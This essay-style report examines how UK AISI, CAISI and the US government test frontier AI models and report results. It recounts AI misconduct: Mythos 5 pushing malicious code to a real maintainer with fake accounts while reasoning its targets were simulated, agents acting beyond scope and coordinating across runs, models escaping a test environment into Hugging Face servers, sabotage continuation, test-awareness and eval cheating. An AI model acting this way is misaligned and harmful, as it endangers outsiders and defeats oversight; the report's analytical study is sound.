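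CAISI also limited how much each agent could read and write, with a budget of 1 million weighted tokens for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond and 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified. Output tokens count in full, unique input tokens count at 23%, and total input tokens count at another 2%. For example, an agent that writes 300,000 tokens and reads 1 million unique tokens, rereading them until its total input reaches 20 million, would use 930,000 weighted tokens. Equal budgets make the comparison fairer, but they favor models that need fewer tokens. DeepSeek attributes some of V4's reasoning performance to longer reasoning, so a larger budget might have helped V4.

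CAISI's most important choice was to switch off the system-level safeguards of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 for the capability tests, while leaving the refusals trained into each model. This is right for measuring capability. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%, but GPT-5.5 ran without the filters in its public version. In a separate run of ten ExploitBench tasks with the American models' safeguards on, GLM-5.2 never refused.

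CAISI doesn't state on its V4 page how it set the safeguards on the American models. If it left them on, refusals could have lowered those models' cyber scores and made V4's lag look smaller.

For the safeguard and hijacking tests, CAISI turned the American models' filters back on and ran GLM-5.2 without any, as someone hosting the model would. The 2025 evaluation did not make this difference clear. CAISI also improved the hijacking test by selecting the best of 31 public attacks for each model on one set of scenarios, then testing that attack on another set so that a lucky result in the first couldn't inflate the score. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. Attacks that an automated system tailored to the model did better, although that test covered only one malicious task. The cyber safeguards test had only 30 requests, so each answer changed the result by more than 3 percentage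 points.

### The price comparison

CAISI found that V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. This finding also depends on CAISI's method, which counted only tasks that both models solved. That limits the comparison to equal work but leaves out the cost of failed attempts.

New input to V4 cost more than twice as much, $1.74 per million tokens against $0.75, but output cost less and cached input cost only about a fifth as much. Agents reread the same text many times, so V4's lower cache price gives it an advantage in long tasks.

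In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AISI found a much larger cost difference by comparing V4 with Opus 4.5. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, V4 cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. CAISI could not have found a gap like this because it excluded American models that cost significantly more per token than V4. CAISI's choice suits a buyer looking for the cheapest adequate model, while AISI's suits someone asking what a former frontier capability now costs.

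### A second laboratory's estimate

AISI also provided a partial check on the lag by giving models 70 narrow cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. CAISI found the same match for cyber using different tasks. Agreement between two institutes is much stronger evidence than a narrow confidence interval from one, though AISI and CAISI work closely together.

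AISI found that V4 lagged by five months on the narrow tasks. On a simulated attack on a corporate network, V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier. The lag therefore depends on the task, even within cybersecurity. These results don't contradict CAISI's estimate of eight months, which covers five domains.

AISI also found that V4 occasionally refused a cyber task, and AISI got around this by retrying. CAISI didn't report whether refusals had affected V4's cyber score. If CAISI counted them as failures, it would have underestimated what V4 can do for a persistent user.

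### Authors, dates and silent updates

Neither assessment names an author, although CAISI's guide to statistical models for AI benchmarks, NIST AI 800-3, lists six. With names, readers could see who is responsible for the technical choices and what expertise they have. It would be reasonable to argue for anonymity because staff might face political or commercial pressure over a finding about a named company, but CAISI didn't make that argument. It also mentioned no response from DeepSeek or Z.ai to its findings, although it did present Z.ai's published claims alongside its own results.

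NIST marks the V4 page as released on 1 May and updated on 2 May but does not list the changes. Anyone who quoted the page on the first day would have to find an archived copy to tell whether the update fixed a typing error or altered a score.

The cover of the GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July, but the text gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July. According to the report's web page, CAISI (2026) completed the assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July, so someone evidently edited the text in between. The stock market figure is harmless, but readers can't tell whether anything else changed in those nine days.

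CAISI's July report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of about 0.9, but the later *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives it 24% on the same benchmark. NIST released the assessment on 23 July and updated it on 12 August, again without a list of changes. The two agencies may have rerun the test or changed a setting, but they didn't explain the new number.

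## UK AI Security Institute tests of Claude and GPT models

The weights of Claude models and most GPT models are not public, so the UK's AISI needs the developers' cooperation to test them before release or with safeguards switched off. CAISI, by contrast, could download the weights of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2.

### The joint reports of 2024

In April 2024, AISI and the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, agreed to test advanced models together and share access to them. They published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024, four weeks after its release on 22 October, and one of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December, 13 days after its release on 5 December. The institutes called both evaluations "pre-deployment" because they tested the models before release, but the public could use both models before it could read the results.

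The institutes compared each model with earlier ones from both companies, and called their findings preliminary because they had limited time. The tests were small. On 40 public cybersecurity challenges, o1 solved 18 (45%) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The Claude report also showed that, in most cases, publicly known jailbreaks got past the safeguards that the US institute tested. Relying on voluntary access evidently did not prevent the institutes from publishing unfavourable results.

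After o1, AISI did not announce another evaluation of a named model on its blog for almost a year, until 26 November 2025. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, from December 2025, draws on two years of evaluations, so testing continued during that time. But trends across many models are of little use to readers who want to know about a specific one.

### The 2026 cyber evaluations

AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into over many steps. In spring 2026, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 was one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks and the second, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, to complete one of these simulated attacks from start to finish. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* noted that the simulated network had no active defences. The result therefore shows that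 GPT-5.5 can carry out a long attack when nobody is trying to stop it, but not that it can break into a well-defended company.

The comparison between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview soon went out of date. About a month after Mythos Preview launched, ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quoted AISI's results for a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model. The newer checkpoint completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Both versions were called "Mythos Preview", so a statement that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview is hard to interpret without a date or version number.

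Ten attempts also leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 31% to 83% for the first range and from 11% to 60% for the second. Ten attempts are enough to show that the model can succeed, which was AISI's main question, but not enough to compare two models that both sometimes succeed.

Two other AISI publications from July 2026 make its cyber scores harder to interpret. In one, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a model that solves a task may not have used the intended skill. In the other, AISI showed that raising the limit on computing power changes both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. A score therefore needs to be reported with its computing budget, as CAISI's token limits also showed.

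Ranges can also become too easy. In December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult range AISI had built. Once several models can finish a range, readers can no longer learn much from it about which model is stronger.

### Claude models as research agents

AISI tests what models tend to do as well as what they can do. Tendencies are harder to test because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

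*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 1 April 2026) examined whether models would sabotage AI safety research. The researchers tested GPT-5 alongside Anthropic's Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and they also had a snapshot of Opus 4.5 from before its release. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company, while a second model played the user and simulated the results of the assistant's actions. An automated grader flagged some transcripts as sabotage, but the researchers read a sample of these and found only false alarms.

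Later that month, AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* extended the work to 297 scenarios. AISI tested pre-release snapshots of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and again found no spontaneous sabotage. AISI built the scenarios by combining a limited set of motives, methods and threats, so they were not a random sample of real research tasks. If they had been, and each had run once, zero cases in 297 would have put the true rate of sabotage below about 1%.

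AISI then gave the models a task history in which sabotage had already begun. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. The web summary has no sample sizes for these figures. Chance could explain the difference between 7% and 3% if each model had 100 inputs, but almost certainly not if each had 1,000.

The most important limitation is that all four models could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real use when asked. A model that behaves well in a test it can recognise might behave worse elsewhere. AISI states this limitation in the summary, so people who read only that part will see it.

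### Length, authors and versions

AISI's publications on named models range from short web pages to papers with appendices. Two of the longer ones came out in autumn 2026. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's new model would attack outside software projects during a simulated hacking exercise. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that the real target uses. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied a real attempt at such an attack, which happened during AISI's testing in July.

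| Publication | Models | Named authors | Size of the test | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 1 April | Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Opus 4.5 snapshot | 5 | Five sets of scenarios | About 13 pages |
| AISI, late April | Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 snapshots, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | None on the web page | 297 scenarios | Web summary of a longer report |
| Souly and colleagues, September | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 | 5 | 100 scenarios, five runs each, fewer for GPT-5.5 | About 10 pages |
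| Järviniemi and colleagues, October | Eight Claude and GPT models | 6 | 100 scenarios, two to five runs each for the main results | About 20 pages |

The three papers name their authors, unlike CAISI's 2026 assessments, so readers can find out, for example, that an author of the GPT-6 Astra report, listed as an AISI research affiliate, is also the first author of Petri. Anthropic published Petri, the open-source tool that AISI adapted for all three papers. AISI also used Claude models to run the simulations, and in October it used Opus 5 to classify the results of a comparison that included Opus 5. None of this means that the findings favour Anthropic, whose Mythos 5 came out worst, but AISI could easily have added a second grader from another company as a precaution.

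The sample sizes help readers interpret discrepancies. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs in the September report and 32% in the October paper. The September report describes five runs per scenario and the October paper three, and a difference of 3 percentage points could easily arise by chance in samples of this size. CAISI changed GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score without explaining why or giving readers similar information to help them interpret the change.

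Readers still have to check which scenarios a number comes from. Souly and colleagues report several findings from the ten scenarios that had most often provoked GPT-6 Astra in early testing. The model attacked in 26 of 50 runs (52%) on that subset, a much higher rate than across all 100 scenarios. The researchers label these results clearly, but a journalist could easily quote the 52% as the model's general rate.

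### What voluntary access does to a report

In September 2025, AISI described its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Under a voluntary arrangement, the company decides which version of an unreleased model to provide and when. Even a developer acting in good faith could supply a snapshot weeks before training ends, and the released model would then differ from the one in the report.

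Snapshots are also difficult to check afterwards. In their April paper, Souly and colleagues had to use the released Opus 4.5 for one comparison because of "availability issues" with the snapshot. They added that the two versions gave very similar results on other measures. But outsiders never had access to the snapshot, and AISI's summary of the later April study gives no dates for its two snapshots.

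The depth of access varies too. AISI could read the full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, for the Claude models in the case study but not for GPT-5. This made some comparisons between the companies impossible or lopsided, because AISI has more chances to catch a model mentioning that it suspects a test when it can read the model's reasoning. By September OpenAI was providing the full chain of thought for GPT-6 Astra, and AISI based several of its more worrying findings on that reasoning. A company that gives more access can therefore end up with a worse report, which creates an incentive to give less.

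Developers may also have a say over what AISI publishes. For the October investigation, Järviniemi and colleagues disclosed that, under terms agreed with Anthropic, a small number of researchers at both organisations could analyse the full transcripts, and a larger group could see versions with sensitive information removed. The results come from the full transcripts, so redaction didn't limit the analysis. The disclosed terms don't cover whether Anthropic could ask for changes to AISI's text, and a sentence on that would have been helpful.

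AISI has not published a rule that commits it to release unfavourable results. Its record is fairly good, since it reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than its predecessors and that when Mythos Preview continued sabotage, it often disguised what it was doing. But when AISI publishes nothing about a model, readers can't tell whether the institute ran no test, found nothing of interest or kept a bad result private. AISI could fix this by publishing a list of the models it has tested and the test dates, even where the findings have to stay secret.

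A statutory testing regime could settle these questions by requiring developers to hand over the release version and setting rules for publication. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim in vaguer terms. In October 2026 AISI was still setting out technical best practices that it would develop with industry. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and demand access to them.

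The argument against compulsion is that companies may give a regulator only what the law requires. AISI currently gets models with filters disabled and reasoning visible, and a law drafted in 2024 might not have required either. Voluntary access has that advantage, but it depends on each company's continued goodwill, and a company that expects a bad result is the most likely to withdraw. A law could set a minimum and still let companies agree to provide more. It would also have to set security standards for the tester, as events in July 2026 showed.

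### The incident of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July, AI agents that AISI was testing took action against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) dates AISI's public disclosure to 4 August, a week after AISI discovered the problem.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents were trying to solve a hacking challenge on a cyber range. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It found no evidence of real-world harm, though it acknowledged that some actions had a limited effect.

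AISI's disclosure is better than most of the documents discussed so far. AISI published the number of runs, released a technical report alongside the web page, told GitHub, which hosted the project, before publication, and planned an outside review by the evaluation group METR. It also admitted specific mistakes. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the intended scope.

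Some of AISI's wording is more favourable to itself than the facts justify. AISI wrote that it had identified the behaviour through its own procedures, which is true, but general network monitoring caught it up to three days after it began, and nobody was watching the agents as they worked. AISI also called the test "a controlled evaluation", although the lack of control over internet access was a large part of the problem. Organisations that investigate themselves tend to choose favourable wording, which is a good reason for the METR review.

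AISI later scanned around 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations for similar cases that it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened internet controls, introduced real-time monitoring and could resume most of the testing it had paused.

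### Nineteen actions or ten runs

AISI counted 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Two of the actions came from one GPT-5.6 Sol run, and the other 17 came from nine Mythos 5 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
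| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the models "took 19 actions to try to hack third-parties". The number of actions is easier to quote than the share of runs in which anything went wrong, but dividing 19 by the 122 runs gives 16%, which is twice that share.

Actions are a poor unit to count because one leads to another. An agent that decides to deceive a maintainer will create an account, submit code, post a supportive comment from a second account and edit its earlier messages when someone objects. A person reading the transcript could count that as one action or four. AISI wrote that the 19 actions arose mainly from "a single sustained line of activity by one agent". Nine Mythos 5 runs produced 17 actions, so one run could account for as many as nine of them.

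Ignoring clustering also makes the evidence that the models differ look stronger than it is. If the two models were equally likely to go out of scope in any run, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 9 of 43 runs against 1 of 35 would be about 2%. Treating the 19 actions as independent events would put that chance at about 0.2%.

The runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Some of the nine Mythos 5 runs may have gone wrong because an earlier one had. The 95% confidence intervals for the two rates, 11% to 35% for Mythos 5 and roughly 0.5% to 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol, are therefore too narrow. The faulty prompts could also have distorted the comparison if one model received them more often, but AISI's web page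 doesn't break them down by model.

Mythos 5 was probably more prone to this behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's test, but the July data alone are a weak basis for saying how much more.

### What the October investigations added

AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. The main question was whether Mythos 5 believed it was attacking a real person. During the test it called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

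During a long task, a model writes summaries of its own progress so that it can continue when its memory fills up. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that misdescribed real people as simulated. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue from each edited summary, with another AI model simulating the internet, and separately asked it whether an attack would do harm.

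With about four added statements, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 statements. "Continued" includes preparing an attack, so not all of these samples involved a new attempt to deliver malicious code. Five of the six other models also frequently attacked after giving such answers. However, when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear for just three models, all of them Claude.

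The researchers also added a section to the summary that told Mythos 5 not to attack, which cut its attack rate from 100% to 12% (3 of 25 samples). They rightly presented the remaining attacks as evidence that explicit information did not reliably stop the model, and 12% is far too high for an agent with internet access. GPT-6 Astra responded similarly in September, when a line stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope reduced its attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. In July, AISI had not told the agents that the open internet was off limits, and a plain instruction would probably have prevented much of what happened.

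AISI concluded that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached whatever conclusion let it carry on with the task. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for Claude, though many human programmers have one too. The researchers listed 15 such invalid arguments, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested.

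That one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it seems. The maintainer was in fact real, so researchers looking for bad arguments were always more likely to find them among the arguments that he or she was not. The mismatch between what Mythos 5 answered and what it did is better evidence, because measuring it doesn't require anyone to judge an argument. AISI suspects that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, but acknowledges that its evidence is indirect because it lacks information about the training.

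To find out whether the incident was a fluke, the researchers ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1% or less, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. These results confirm the July ranking of Mythos 5 above GPT-5.6 Sol, with far more data and with no run able to affect the next.

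The newer Claude models had low rates, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, whereas Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether better training or awareness of the test explained the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that they couldn't confidently attribute it to training. The GPT-6 Astra results have a different problem. The model correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might have been more careful with real people.

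Anthropic examined the main transcript and those of the other eight Mythos 5 runs. It explicitly reported the figure of nine runs in 43, which readers of AISI's web page had to calculate by subtraction. Two analyses of the same transcripts are valuable, but the teams shared and discussed their findings as they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two groups working independently. AISI is giving METR the transcripts for a third analysis.

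### Why the test settings belong in the sentence

AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity. The agents could not have reached anyone without internet access, and the filters might have stopped some or all of the attempts, though it is impossible to tell from the July runs how many. The statement "Mythos 5 attacked a software developer" is true, but without these details readers will probably picture a customer's chatbot attacking a stranger.

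A fair one-sentence summary would be that Mythos 5 took action against outsiders in 9 of 43 runs of a hard hacking exercise, with open internet access and its cyber safeguards off. Axios included both settings in a single bullet point and added that nobody had told the models to avoid the internet. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, mentioned the missing filters but wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". AISI did not intend the attack, but it had chosen to allow internet access.

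Readers also need the settings to distinguish this incident from others that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three earlier cases in which Claude models gained access to real systems after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. Anthropic later counted four, and said that in all of them Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. A model told this has much more reason to believe that its targets are fake. Counting AISI's case with those four in a total for Claude would mix two quite different failures.

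Companies can also rely too heavily on the test settings as a defence. A classifier is separate from the model, so switching it off reveals what the model attempts without causing it. The defence is weaker for Mythos 5 than for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI wrote that the tested configurations were not commercially available, but iTnews reported that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations without the classifiers built into Fable 5, a related model that is generally available. For those organisations, the July test was closer to normal use than the phrase "safeguards off" suggests.

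## US testing of frontier models under an unpublished framework, 2026

In 2026, the US government arranged to examine American models before their release, but it has not published the rules or any results. AISI, which relied on voluntary access to American models that year, published much of what it found.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to the *Complaint* (2026) from Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing to obtain the rules, the order gave federal agencies 60 days to complete two tasks. They had to create a classified benchmarking process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" and set up a voluntary framework for early access to those models. Under the framework, a developer would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to a covered model before release. Selected "trusted partners" would then get access before the general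 public.

Some of what followed is on the public record, and some rests on the word of unnamed officials.

| 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order | Published text |
| By 9 June | Officials tell CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews | Unnamed sources |
| 31 July | Date on the framework document | Government index of withheld records |
| 4 August | White House shows the framework to selected companies | Unnamed sources |
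| 1 September | Protect Democracy sues | Court filings |
| September | White House science office releases 132 pages, nearly all redacted | Released pages |
| 30 October | Government withholds 30 records, including the framework | Letter to Protect Democracy |
| By November | CAISI becomes CAISSI | NIST's website |
| By November | CAISSI officials receive a request to report informally to the White House | Two unnamed former officials |

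### What CAISI stopped publishing

The Wall Street Journal first reported the pause. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal's sources said that CAISI was to stop issuing public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order, but would keep testing models internally. The sources named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials responsible. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the pause, saying that numerous agencies contribute to the President's AI agenda.

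No written order has become public. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science director asking them to let CAISI publish. His letter, released as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers only to "reports" of the directive and cites the same Journal article in a footnote, so it doesn't corroborate the article's account.

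CAISI does not appear to have halted publication generally. It had published evaluations of Chinese models in September and December 2025 and in May 2026. In the six weeks after the Journal's story, it published two more, one on GLM-5.2 and one with AISI on Kimi K3. NIST also lists a later item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August. The GLM-5.2 report includes capability scores for American models such as GPT-5.5 for comparison.

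Reports on new American models around the time of their release are missing. However, NIST's list includes no pre-deployment evaluation of an American model after the joint evaluation of o1 in December 2024, so CAISI had already gone almost eighteen months without publishing one when the pause began. The pause may have blocked reports that were nearly ready, and it may briefly have applied to Chinese models too, but there is no public evidence of either.

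The center publishes on Chinese models and on methods, but not on new American models. The US government has published 21 pages about GLM-5.2 but nothing comparable about GPT-5.6. The Associated Press was therefore too sweeping when it wrote in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research", in a story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). By early December, NIST's list also included practices for handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring "uplift", or how much AI adds to what people could do without it. GAO's chatbot test lacked that comparison.

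### The lawsuit and the seven-page framework

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told Axios that the framework was finished. The official declined to describe it, saying that its being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies reviewed it in Washington (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Fortune). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

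Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, the names of the participants and the legal basis on 7 August, and sued on 1 September. The first release came quickly. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes it as 132 mostly blank pages from the White House science office, with little beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussion.

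Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, but the government still declined to produce the key documents. On 30 October Cairncross's office, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), answered for all four agencies that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the accompanying index:

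- a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models"
- a seven-page draft of the executive order, dated 24 May
- 28 emails and letters to AI companies, 46 pages in all, identifying trusted partners

The index is more informative than the 132 pages. The messages about trusted partners date from 25 June to 17 September, an average of one every three days, so officials were choosing who got early access both before and after the framework was created. The government cited the draft order as its record of the framework's legal authority. The draft includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, but it predates the framework by more than two months. The search found no legal analysis of the framework itself.

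One of the grounds for withholding the framework also seems to conflict with the official's remark in August that the document was not classified. The government cited the exemption for national security secrets, which applies only to properly classified information. Unless the official was mistaken or someone classified the document later, the exemption doesn't apply.

US law also requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, as Protect Democracy (2026) had asked them to do. ONCD replied that there were no such parts. But the executive order already discloses the 30-day access period and the existence of trusted partners, so the seven pages about them probably contain something the government could safely release. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

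### What outsiders cannot check

Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) collects press accounts that roughly describe the framework. According to people briefed on White House meetings, the framework covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could endanger national security, but defines neither condition clearly. Officials from several parts of the administration would examine each model in a high-security environment, with access restricted even for the company's employees.

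If that is right, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 fall outside the framework because they are open-weight, and so would an American open-weight model with the same abilities as a covered one. A smaller company with a closed model can't work out for itself whether the framework applies. Customers can't tell whether a given model went through the process at all, because the government publishes no list of the models it has reviewed.

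Outsiders also don't know what the reviewers test. Budd's letter describes the classified benchmarks as measuring cyber capability, but doesn't specify whether the review also covers biological weapons or how a model behaves when it isn't being monitored. To show why this matters, Protect Democracy cites an incident in July, when OpenAI models under internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By 26 August, OpenAI had published a 37-page account, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts. None of these groups could tell from public documents whether the government's review would detect a model prone to the same behavior.

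The tests may have no pass mark. The executive order rules out mandatory licensing, so officials might study a model for 30 days and the company might then release it whatever they found. Protect Democracy goes beyond the evidence when it writes that the executive branch is "deciding which models may be released" under this regime. But calling the testing "voluntary" may be just as misleading, because any developer that saw what happened to Anthropic has a strong reason to take part. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive to Anthropic, and within ninety minutes the company had suspended worldwide access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

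It is also impossible to tell whether the government treats similar models alike. The cases from that summer look quite different from each other:

- Anthropic's two models remained under export controls until 30 June, 18 days after the directive.
- OpenAI limited its new models to partners approved by the government, at the government's request, before the public debut of GPT-5.6 on 9 July.
- Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

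In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar explained that officials feared users could get around Fable 5's safeguards with the right prompts. That can't be the whole criterion, since GAO's investigators had got around the safeguards of four companies' chatbots that spring. Officials may have thought a bypass would be much more dangerous with a model as capable as Fable 5, which would be a fair distinction. But only published criteria and results could show that they applied it to everyone. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time, which makes proof of equal treatment more important than usual.

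All three cases began before the framework's date, and the administration may have written the framework partly to make such decisions more consistent. If so, the administration has an unusually good reason to publish it.

### Three reasons for secrecy

Some test results are dangerous to publish. A transcript of a model breaking into a network, for example, is close to a set of instructions. The government could put the tasks and transcripts in a restricted annex and publish the model version, the areas tested, the number of tasks and the overall result. GAO did something similar when it published its outcome and withheld its prompts.

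A developer who knew the exact score that makes a model "covered" could aim just below it. It is therefore defensible for the order to classify the benchmarking process, and Protect Democracy didn't ask for the benchmarks or thresholds. But this argument doesn't apply to how long a review lasts, who conducts it or whether a company can contest the findings.

Developers also have a legitimate interest in confidentiality. The abilities and launch date of an unreleased model are valuable to competitors, though much less so after release, when any customer can test it. The names of trusted partners may need protection for longer, because ONCD derived them from confidential customer lists and because hackers might target a power company known to have an unreleased model that is good at hacking. The government could still publish the selection criteria and the number of partners in each industry,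 so that a software firm left out of the program could see which criteria it did not meet.

The last reason is that a test can lose its value once people know what is in it. The AP compared AI testing with US crash tests, whose results the government publishes. A carmaker that designs a car to do well in a known crash test will usually make it safer in real crashes of that kind, but an AI developer that trains a model on known questions may only inflate its score. If the test measures dangerous abilities, the developer may want a low score and could train the model to refuse or fail those particular questions. This is a convincing argument for keeping the questions private, but a much weaker one for hiding the protocol. Knowing that a test has 200 cyber tasks and allows five attempts at each doesn't help a model solve them or help a developer make it fail them.

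### A public protocol with private questions

NIST was already trying out this kind of arrangement through its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched on 27 July, four days before the date on the framework. The Technology Test and Evaluation Division, a different part of the agency, runs AITE. NIST's road map (2026) describes a "sequestered testbed environment" in which volunteers' models are tested on data that their developers have not seen.

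NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists three initial tasks, which test how well models that handle both images and text can analyze images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The specifications are public, and models in the same task get the same data and metrics. NIST plans to add language tasks and other types of AI system later, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

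An outsider can therefore judge, without access to the data, whether a task is sensible, whether the metric suits it and whether the rules are the same for everyone. The design could also keep private questions on the agency's own servers, which CAISI couldn't do when it compared American models with GLM-5.2.

AITE is an easier case than a national security review because its genomics tasks can't be used to build a weapon, and because developers have much more to lose if someone steals a frontier model's weights from a government machine. But press accounts of the framework describe a high-security environment with logged access, so the administration seems to have accepted the need for one. It could adopt AITE's division between public rules and private data without adopting its level of security.

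A public protocol won't reveal flaws in tasks that are kept private. Security-cleared reviewers from outside the testing agency could examine the tasks and full results, then publish a short statement on whether the tasks measured what the agency claimed, whether each company's model ran under equivalent conditions and whether the public summary was accurate. METR and Redwood showed in the Hugging Face incident that outside reviewers can work through a large set of sensitive transcripts and publish useful findings within weeks.

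The government would decide which outside reviewers got clearance, and a reviewer who hoped to be invited back might judge it leniently. Readers would have to trust the reviewer instead of the agency. Still, a statement from a named outsider whose reputation would suffer if it were false would be better than no statement.

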